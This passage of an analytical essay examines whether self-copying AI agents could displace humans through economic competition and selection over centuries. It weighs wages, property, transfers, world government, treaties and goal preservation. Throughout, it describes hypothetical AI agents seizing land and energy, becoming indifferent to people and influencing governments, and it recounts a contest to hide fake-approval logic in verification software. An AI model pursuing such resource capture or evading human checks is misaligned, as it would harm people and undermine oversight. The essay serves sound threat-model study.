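Greater efficiency could greatly increase the number of AI agents without increasing their competition with humans. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold each year. If ten times as many copies could run on the same power, K₂ would be ten times as large, but each copy's effect on humans, α₁₂, would fall to about a tenth. Their product, which determines whether agents exclude humans, would stay about the same. Human numbers therefore depend on the total resources agents use, regardless of how many agents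 share them.

Total energy use may keep rising because new uses offset the gains in efficiency. Making videos, working through long chains of reasoning and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

### Limits on chips and power

Copying a model's weights may take only minutes, but each copy needs a chip to run on. Once every available chip is busy, a new copy can run only by slowing or replacing an existing one. Over longer periods, the agent population can grow only as fast as people or machines add computing power or use it more efficiently.

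Shortages are already slowing this growth. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, more than manufacturers can easily supply, and many projects are waiting for grid connections. Some American developers plan to generate their own electricity from gas, but they have to build 30–70% more generating capacity than they need so that the supply is reliable.

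A data centre can open within two or three years, but power plants and transmission lines often take longer, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Money is another constraint. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expects this to rise by a further 75% in 2026. The companies can no longer pay for this from their own funds alone, so expansion could slow if investors lost confidence.

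None of these limits is permanent. The IEA thinks data centres' electricity use could rise faster after 2030 if manufacturers overcome the shortages. But after 35 years of growth at 17% a year, data centres would use as much energy as the world's homes, transport and industry use now. Sustaining that growth would require a vast expansion of mining, manufacturing and power generation, with either many more workers or machines able to do most of the work.

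### Wages and the cost of a copy

Agents could also reduce what people can afford without directly taking anything from them. The economic argument starts from conditions before the Industrial Revolution, when, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes, land was scarce and technology improved very slowly. Each additional worker on the same land produced less than the last, and the population grew until an additional worker produced just enough to live on.

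During industrialisation, factories and machines could multiply faster than workers, so labour became the scarce input and wages rose. If software could do any job, companies could add labour by running more copies, and labour would no longer be scarce.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, works out what would happen to wages. Computers initially do only a few jobs, and because they make the remaining human work more valuable, wages rise. Eventually they become cheap enough to replace people on a large scale. Nobody will then pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. If P is the price of the machine, I the interest rate and d the yearly rate at which computer prices fall, the annual wage becomes

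(I + d) × P.

The formula includes the interest rate because the buyer could have invested the money elsewhere, and it includes d because the machine loses value as newer ones get cheaper. Suppose interest is 5% and computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35%. If a machine that can replace one worker costs $100,000, the wage is about $40,000 a year. It falls to $20,000 after two years and $1,250 after ten.

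The formula leaves out the cost of power, which keeps wages from falling to zero. If the machine uses one kilowatt and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it costs about $880 a year to run continuously. A person in a rich country could not live on that. Hanson accepts that wages might fall below what humans need to survive.

The argument applies equally to uploads, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. Uploads would work for little more than the cost of running them, because an employer could always make another copy. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Hanson's later work describes an economy of uploads that runs too fast for ordinary people to compete in.

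Other economists are less certain that wages would fall. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation would increase output enormously but reduce workers' share of it. If output grew a hundredfold and workers' share fell from 60% to 3%, their total pay would be five times as high as before. If their share fell to 0.3%, their pay would halve. Whether pay rises or falls depends partly on how much production relies on natural resources, which machines cannot multiply as they can labour.

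Wages have risen through two centuries of automation, which supports the optimists. But Barnett argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that this record may not apply to a technology that can replace workers in every task. In the past, people who lost their jobs to machines could move to work that machines couldn't do. This is a good reason not to rely on the historical record, although no existing system can replace workers in every task.

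### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that people would always have something to sell. Even if agents are better at everything, they may earn more by concentrating on the work where their lead is greatest and leaving the rest to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. An agent that earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs would waste its time gardening, even if it gardened five times as fast as a person.

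The argument from comparative advantage holds as long as the number of agents is limited. But if running another agent costs $2 an hour, someone can start one just for gardening. If it does as much in an hour as a person does in five, nobody will pay a human gardener more than 40 cents an hour. People may still find work because of comparative advantage, but it does not guarantee that their pay will cover food.

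The economics writer Noah Smith bases the argument on computing power being limited, according to Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Smith recognises an exception if computing power can be made from energy, since it might then be profitable to starve humans to make more AI. The energy that kept people alive would be worth more to buyers of computing power than to employers of human workers.

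Horses are an unfavourable precedent for humans. Hanson notes that horses became more useful when people built better carriages, but cars then replaced them. Horses could still pull things, but their work was often worth less than their feed.

People might keep some jobs, plausibly in live performance and personal care, because customers want a human to do them. In Hanson's model, wages would then rise with the economy, even if these jobs were only a small part of it. But wages could keep rising only if buyers still valued human service and could not get a convincing substitute. If most income went to agents with no such preference, demand from other humans would have to support these jobs.

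Mohseni identifies a more general weakness in the reply. Trade makes both sides better off than they would be without it, but if agents already control much of the land and energy, people who don't trade could be much poorer than they were before AI. They might then accept a trade that improves their situation but still leaves them worse off than before AI.

In his model, AI's willingness to share resources depends heavily on whether it needs people. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people in the model need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as before. If that quarter is also enough to sustain the human work AI relies on, an AI that cares nothing for people will agree to give it to them only if it would produce less than three quarters as much without them. If the AI needs no human help, it will agree only if people could otherwise destroy more than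 a quarter of what it could produce.

Mohseni assumes that AI becomes less dependent on people as it becomes more capable. This seems plausible, but an AI that could outperform every office worker might still need people to maintain its power supply.

### Owning the machines

People who cannot live on wages might live on what they own. Hanson says that income per person could rise rapidly, even as wages collapsed, if humans kept a fixed share of the economy's capital. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan restates Hanson's view that people will live well above subsistence, while a much larger number of machines earn only enough to keep running. This would be an extreme case of relative displacement without absolute displacement.

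Human owners could become much richer even if their share of all wealth fell. If their wealth grew by 4% a year while total wealth grew by 6%, after a century they would have about 50 times as much as at the start, but their share would be only about 15% of what it was. They could buy far more manufactured goods than before.

People might be able to buy less land even as they grow richer, because its supply is nearly fixed. If land prices rise as fast as the economy, those owners, though 50 times richer, can buy only about 15% as much land as before. A falling share of wealth could therefore lead to absolute displacement if people had to keep buying food or space from a limited supply. Hanson's model does not cover this case because it has no separate price for land or food.

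People who owned enough farmland and energy supplies to live on would be safe from rising prices if they did not sell. But many would be tempted to sell, since agents that earned more from the land could outbid other people. A law could forbid the sale of a basic holding, which would protect later generations from their parents' decisions. It would also stop people from selling to fund something they valued more.

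Capital is also unevenly distributed. Human owners might receive an enormous total income while most people had no wages and almost no assets. Average income would then be a poor measure of whether most people could afford to raise children.

Humans would also need their property protected. Mohseni reports that Hanson would rely on a legal system that both people and machines accept, so that humans could live on their investments like pensioners. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites 2018 work in which the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider the possibility that competition could make basic necessities unaffordable for people as agents multiplied and replaced human labour. People might also become too weak to defend their property rights.

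Pensioners own a great deal today without being physically strong, because governments enforce their claims and other people expect to grow old too. Agents would not expect to grow old, so they would lack that reason to respect human property. They might have other reasons, such as wanting their own contracts to be secure or having no reason to attack people they no longer needed. These could be enough, but if they were not, people would have little means of restoring their rights.

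### Transfers

Governments could tax the owners of machines and distribute the money to everyone. If the economy grew a hundredfold and prices stayed the same, giving every living person today's average income would take 1% of output, so the cost would not be a major obstacle at first.

However, a payment fixed in money would buy less if agents drove up the prices of food, energy and housing. Governments could instead guarantee access to these things, or raise the payment whenever their prices rose.

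Inherited fertility could make transfers harder to sustain. If the human population doubled every century, as Hanson expects in the long run, it would be about a thousand times larger after a millennium. If the economy had not grown in that time, maintaining payments per person that began at 1% of output in total would require ten times the economy's output. Scarcity would return even if agents took nothing more from people. But this danger is remote while most countries have fertility below replacement, and transfers could still protect people for several centuries.

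A more immediate question is why governments would keep paying people. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, in Mohseni's summary, that states have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thinking. A government whose revenue and armed forces came from machines would have less to fear from angry citizens. Some governments with large oil revenues share them generously, so dependence on workers is not the only reason to provide for people. But the recipients would have less power to object if the payments stopped.

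### Whether AI changes human births

Human numbers could fall without anyone starving. If housing and education became too expensive, people might have fewer children than it takes to replace themselves. There is little direct evidence on whether AI has had any such effect so far. Lo and Zhao assume values for AI's influence on human population growth rather than estimating them from births. The long decline in fertility began decades before people started using language models, so AI cannot have caused most of it. In future, AI could lower births by making young people's incomes less secure or by providing companionship that replaces relationships. It could also raise them by improving fertility treatment or making housework and childcare easier. The cause of any decline would matter for the fourth premise. If agents bid up the price of homes until couples could no longer afford children,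 that would be absolute displacement. If people had enough resources but preferred to spend their time with machines, human numbers might fall just as far, though not because agents had won a competition for what people need.

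## Whether selection can be halted or redirected

The fifth premise is that nothing halts or redirects selection for centuries. An interruption could leave the displacement of humans incomplete. In *Future Fertility*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects that limits on births in some countries would only delay selection, as long as enough people elsewhere remain free to choose. By the same reasoning, a few unrestrained lineages of artificial agents would be enough to keep selection going, because their descendants would eventually outnumber all the others.

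Stopping selection would not necessarily protect humans. A world government could end all competition and still decide to replace people with machines. Agents could also stop evolving after they had taken the land and energy that people need.

### Two futures that almost nobody would choose

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom challenges the belief that evolution will keep producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. He considers the past weak evidence for this. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone able to think about the question would be living on a planet where it survived, and would look back on a long history of progress.

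He describes two futures in which complexity keeps growing but the things people value disappear. In one, people become uploads and make many copies of themselves. Uploads can buy arithmetic, language and even decisions about their own lives from specialist modules. Those that prefer to do everything themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only modules trading services, and possibly nobody conscious to benefit from the wealth they produce.

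In the other future, minds stay conscious, but competition leaves them no time for humour, love, games or art. The fittest minds do only repetitive work that slightly improves some measure of output.

Bostrom presents these as possibilities, not predictions. The outsourcing future, for example, depends on whether modules from different minds can work together. If they cannot, human-like minds might remain the most efficient. Play and art might also survive as ways to show ability. He doubts this, because many such displays exist to attract mates, which uploads would not need, and because an auditor who could inspect a mind directly could verify its abilities with less effort.

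He calls agents that keep their consciousness and interests "eudaemonic", and fears that fitter agents without these qualities will replace them. He sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon, so a world where contented uploads have completely displaced biological humans could be a good outcome by his standard. His remedies need not protect biological humans unless someone adds that as a separate aim.

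### Why the remedy would have to be global

One remedy would be to prevent the fitter agents from arising. Bostrom rejects this because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. The alternative is to change conditions so that eudaemonic agents do better. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise complete minds. If outsourcers grew by 10% a year and eudaemonic agents by 5%, a tax that took half of the outsourcers' growth would remove their advantage. The tax would not have to eliminate the outsourcers, who might do useful work.

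People could spend their own money on preserving what they value, without any government policy. But more productive agents might rob them or influence the law in their own favour. Everyone might also leave the expense to others, and people's descendants might stop caring about what their ancestors valued.

A tax in one country would not be enough either. Suppose two countries start out equally large, and one grows by 2% a year because it protects its eudaemonic agents, while the other grows by 3% because it does not. After 300 years, the first has only about 5% of their combined total. A country that foresaw this might abandon its policy long before it fell that far behind. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, meaning a single world authority, could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors.

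A singleton could be, for example, a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. It could also emerge from a conflict. Bostrom imagines a war in which eudaemonic agents fight alongside others and advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, so the eudaemonic agents on the winning side would be safe afterwards. Humans might secure a similar bargain with agents, but only if they made it while they still had something to offer.

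### Whether a singleton would protect people

A singleton, a single authority governing the whole world, is the clearest way to block displacement. It could forbid agents from taking farmland, limit how many copies run or reserve part of the energy supply for people. No agent could escape these rules by moving elsewhere, so Hanson's unrestrained competitor would not exist. But the same power makes a singleton dangerous, and Bostrom warns that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

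Advanced AI might make such a regime more likely. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores the possibility that human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, which he calls a tail risk (unlikely but severe). Rulers who did not depend on workers or soldiers might have no reason to keep the rest of humanity alive, so they could end selection among agents and still let human numbers fall.

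A singleton could also be mistaken. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill calls for institutions strong enough to slow cultural competition while people spend perhaps centuries working out what a good future would be. Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that such institutions could fix values in place sooner than competition would. He suspects that many supporters of regulation think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose in open competition.

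This objection is strongest against a government that tries to manage values in general. Bostrom says a singleton could be minimal and hardly disturb the lives of its inhabitants. One that only stopped agents from taking the resources people need would not have to decide what a good life is. But it would have to find and stop violators anywhere on Earth, and an institution able to do that could easily do much more.

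A world government might not last, either. Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time left for life on Earth. Hanson adds that a united Earth would probably meet competitors from other civilisations in about a billion years. These objections are serious for a claim about the whole future but much weaker here, because a government that lasted a thousand years would outlast the centuries in which displacement is projected. If the same agents still existed when it fell, however, it would only have postponed the problem.

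History gives some support to both sides. Small bands have given way to states and a connected world economy, and Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, sees a similar trend towards cooperation in the evolution of multicellular organisms. He considers it unclear whether competition or a unified government will determine the future. *One Big Organism* suggests that selection might end if the trend continued until all life fused into a single organism, leaving no competitors to select between. But larger units have so far competed with each other, and a trend towards fewer competitors need not continue until only one is left.

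### Treaties and defences

Assadi disagrees that only a singleton could control evolution. He studies what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win conflicts over it. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. This is a useful precedent for displacement because greater numbers were enough for the farmers to win, even though their lives were no better.

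Coordination between independent powers might prevent artificial agents from displacing humans. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving one spot along each day. They monitored the system themselves. Countries have also jointly restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. An agreement on self-copying agents could require each country to deposit a large sum that it would lose if it cheated, an idea that Assadi takes from proposals for environmental treaties.

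Future powers might build machines together to enforce their agreements, but they would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the machines. A 2015 programming contest shows how hard that could be. Contestants had to write innocent-looking software for verifying nuclear disarmament that would secretly approve fake warheads. The winning program passed objects that contained very little nuclear material. A treaty on software would also be easier to undermine than a limit on fishing, because a single hidden data centre might be enough to break it, while one extra fishing boat does little harm.

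If defence were much easier than attack, agreement would be unnecessary. The Andamanese kept their way of life partly because farming peoples could not reach their islands in the Indian Ocean. People who could protect their land and power supply that well could ignore how quickly agents multiplied elsewhere. They might become a tiny share of the total population, but agents could not starve them. The sea stopped protecting the Andamanese once ships improved, though, and agents might also find new ways past human defences.

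Assadi multiplies the chances that each safeguard will be absent to get a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

Someone who gives each of the three safeguards a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones fail gets a probability of at least 12.5% that competition continues. To get that lower bound under 1%, they would have to give each safeguard a chance of about 80%. The calculation leaves out cases in which humanity first dies out or loses power to uncontrolled AI, and it assumes that nothing else could stop competition. The result is also not the probability of displacement, because competition might lead to a world that nobody chose but that still contained billions of people.

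### Copying goals without error

Selection needs variation, which digital systems may be able to prevent. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could perfectly preserve detailed goals far into the future. AGI here means AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. The paper also argues that institutions run by such systems could competently pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

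Error correction can make accidental changes to stored data very rare. Suppose a stored file has a one-in-a-million chance of damage each year. If a machine keeps three copies, checks them once a year and replaces any copy that differs from the other two, it loses the original only when at least two are damaged in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance of this is about three in a trillion each year. Human values also change because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi notes that AGI systems need not die, and that people or other systems could restore an earlier version of a system that began to drift.

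But a system can change without a copying error, by learning, gaining new abilities or combining its parts with another system's. Bostrom doubts that even advanced agents could foresee all the effects of such changes, and thinks that preventing those effects might require a static society with no experiments. The difficulty is greater when systems design their successors, because a successor with many deliberate changes is not a copy, and people would need a reliable way to check that its goals were the same. Whatever goals today's language models have are mixed up with their skills in the same billions of numbers, so there is no separate file of goals to check.

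In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last a very long time while their values change, and software that never dies still "rots". The comparison with firms is not decisive, because artificial agents, unlike a firm's founders, could be restored from backups. But software often rots because the systems around it change, and storing it more carefully does not solve that problem. The case for lock-in is also underdeveloped, given its importance. *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, describes the blog's earlier discussion of the idea as "pretty hand-wavy".

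Even perfect copying would not stop selection if the population started with more than one type, as the Price equation example showed. Bostrom makes the same point about fitness-maximisers that exist from the start. Selection would end only when one type remained or all types grew at the same rate. Hanson's unrestrained competitor is therefore a strong reply to the goal-preservation argument, since a single unrestrained lineage could copy its own goals just as accurately.

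Whether perfect copying protects humans depends on which goals the agents preserve. If every agent began with a firm rule against taking what people need, perfect copying could block displacement for as long as the rule held, but if the most successful agents were indifferent to people, the same copying would make that indifference permanent.

### Reproducing as a means to something else

An agent can reproduce without valuing reproduction, because almost any long-term aim is easier to achieve with more resources and more copies working on it. An agent that wants to fill the world with music and one that wants only to fill it with copies of itself may therefore behave alike for centuries. If they grow equally fast, selection cannot favour one aim over the other. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012 and says Paul Christiano developed it further the following year.

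The strength of selection against caring about people depends on how much an agent spends on them before competition ends. Suppose two equally large lineages can grow by 5% a year if they reinvest everything. One cares about people and spends a tenth of its growth on them every year, so it grows by 4.5%. After 200 years, it has about 28% of the total. If it had spent nothing on people until then, it would still have half.

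Merely storing instructions for later should take very few resources, because they would add almost nothing to the information a self-copying machine needs anyway. Even if storing them slowed a lineage's growth by 0.01 percentage points a year, its share would fall only from 50% to about 49% in 300 years. After 100,000 years, its share would be less than one part in 10,000. A disadvantage this small is therefore negligible over the period of the projection, but it would matter if competition continued indefinitely.

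Selection could therefore favour patience, but patience is compatible with almost any aim, including cruel ones. *Should we expect the future to be good* examines Christiano's optimistic version of the argument. It recasts his contrast between altruists and egoists as one between people who care about the long term and people who do not, on the grounds that his first premise would otherwise be much less plausible. It then challenges all three of his premises and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain about whether the future will be good.

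The strategy also works only if competition eventually ends. If the patient lineage starts spending resources on its real aims too early, a competitor that keeps reinvesting can overtake it. Assadi mentions a possible end point tens of billions of years from now, when the expansion of the universe will have separated groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another. On Earth, the lineage would need strong defences, a binding agreement or a singleton before it could safely stop reinvesting.

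The delay is the main problem for people, because they need food every year and an agent that cares about humanity can wait 200 years to help. If the agent competes as hard as it can in the meantime, it may take the same farmland and energy as one that cares nothing for humans. It might later bring humans back from stored genetic information and give them a good world, which would be much better than permanent extinction, but the people alive during the competition would still have been displaced. Treating reproduction as a means to other goals thus changes what the displacing agents want, and perhaps what they do once they have won, but it does not prevent displacement.

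### When evolved agents stop reproducing

*A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses humans' invention of contraception to show how far evolved creatures can depart from what selection favoured in their ancestors. People compete much harder for promotions than for chances to donate to sperm or egg banks, which have to pay their donors. Most tyrants did not use their power to have thousands of children. People care about sex, status, love and family, which used to lead to descendants more reliably than they do now.

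Agents might change in the same way. Suppose selection favoured agents that sought processor time, because those with more of it made more copies. An agent might later spend all its processor time on a task it liked and make no copies. Its lineage would stop growing, even though its ancestors had made many copies.

Hanson's point about free competitors is especially strong here. Suppose 999,000 of a million agents stop copying themselves but keep running, while the other 1,000 double in number every year. After ten years, those 1,000 and their copies would outnumber the rest. *One Big Organism* makes the same objection, that individuals who opt out of evolution only create "a world without their kind in it". Bostrom thinks modern humans are in evolutionary disequilibrium, and that if technology and society stopped changing, people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants or a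 strong dislike of contraception.

People who have no children die and leave their places to others, but software agents that make no copies could run for as long as someone maintained their hardware. If such agents controlled all the available chips, agents that tried to copy themselves would have no hardware to run the copies on. Schmidgall and Hays's experiment ended this way, with every cell occupied by a network that never died. Selection could then stop permanently, but only if the existing agents defended their chips.

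Agents might lose interest in copying themselves too late to help humans. If they had already filled the world's data centres, they would still use as much power as before, and they could want more power without wanting more copies. An end to reproduction prevents displacement only if it comes early and the agents' demand for resources also stops growing.

Breeding agents to be friendly might not protect people, just as selection for reproduction did not stop humans from using contraception. *A lot of people want kids* imagines a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to disease. It predicts that most parents would eventually accept the treatment because they want healthy children more than they want to pass on their DNA. AI systems might care about kindness in the same loose way and find substitutes for it that no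 human would recognise as kind. For instance, an agent that had learned to enjoy grateful replies might prefer to write them itself instead of helping people.

Humans are only one example of a creature outgrowing the aims it evolved with, so this analogy cannot show how often that happens. Many people still want children, and some groups have kept having large families for generations. Agents could likewise keep the aims that people bred into them. But it would be risky to rely on agents losing interest in copying themselves while staying interested in people, since the same process could remove either interest.

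### Ten human generations

Three centuries contain about ten human generations of 30 years each. Software can change much faster, though how much faster depends on what counts as a software generation.

| Process | Time for each step | Steps in 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human generations | 30 years | 10 |
| Training and deployment cycles in Lo and Zhao's model | 3 to 14 months | 250–1,200 |
| A new software version every month | 1 month | 3,600 |
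| New agents at the rate of the Darwin Gödel Machine | About 4 hours | About 626,000 |

The last figure counts new agents one after another, so the longest line of descent would have fewer steps. The other figures assume that the present or imagined pace continues for three centuries, which nobody can know. Still, the difference between people and software is large enough to matter under any of these definitions.

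A type that starts at 1% of a population and has a 1% advantage per generation reaches half the population after about 460 generations. That takes nearly 14,000 years for humans but 38 years for software with a new generation every month. A population of agents could therefore evolve a great deal while human genes hardly changed. But software can go through many versions without much selection, because a single line of models without competitors undergoes none.

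More generations also give safeguards more chances to fail. If each new version has a 0.1% chance of losing a rule that protects people, the rule has a 99% chance of surviving ten versions but less than a 3% chance of surviving 3,600. For the rule to have a 99% chance of surviving 3,600 versions, the risk per version would have to be below about three in a million. Checking each version against the original could reduce the danger, as could the ability to restore an earlier version.

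Copying can be even faster than redesign. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads could double in days or less, since each copy would start as an adult. A single upload that doubled every day would outnumber today's humans in 33 days if it had enough hardware, but shortages of chips and power would soon slow this growth. Humans would have to respond quickly in the first few weeks, though the struggle over resources would still take years or decades. Governments might use that time to regulate agents, but they might also come under the agents' influence.

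### Changes in human reproduction

Human reproduction may also change over three centuries. Bostrom notes that a couple can have at most about one child a year, and that children take about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Artificial wombs could remove the first limit but not the second. If every couple had 20 children by the age of 20, the population would double about every six years, which is extremely fast for humans but still slow compared with copying software. People would also have to raise those children, unless machines did most of the work.

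A higher human growth rate would delay the point when agents outnumbered people, but it would do little to prevent absolute displacement, which depends mainly on resources. Artificial wombs would be more useful after a disaster, when they could help a small surviving population recover sooner if it still had somewhere to live.

Genetic choice could change the direction of human selection. Bostrom expects advanced technology to let parents screen embryos for unwanted mutations, and cloning could avoid mixing genes altogether. If most parents chose embryos for health or intelligence, those traits could spread even if people with them had no more children than others. Parents in groups that value large families could instead choose children likely to want large families, which would speed up the rise in fertility that Hanson expects. Neither choice would stop agents from multiplying, although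 more capable people might control them better.

Longer lives could have a greater effect on human numbers. With 1.4 children per woman, each generation is about 70% as large as the one before. The population eventually shrinks towards zero if people die at the usual ages, but if nobody died, it would grow towards about 3.3 times the size of the first generation. The tenth generation would still be only 4% as large as the first, so very few people would be having children.

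If people lived much longer, humans could stop being a reproducing population in any important sense while their numbers remained higher than ever. Agents might then easily become the main reproducing population without taking anything from anyone. Long-lived people could also keep their property and political power for centuries. Assadi points out that leaders who did not age could stay in office indefinitely, which might help people keep control over AI but would also make an oppressive government harder to outlast.

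In *Theories Of Unnatural Selection*, Hanson predicts a more complete change, in which people over the coming centuries either move their minds into artificial bodies or replace them with new designs. Natural selection of the kind that has shaped life on Earth would then "basically come to an end", though the universe would still contain a vast diversity of competing objects. Biological births could fall to zero even if no agent ever took land or food from a human. Many people who had chosen to move into the new bodies would probably say that humanity had changed its form, but replacement by new designs would be much harder to distinguish from displacement.
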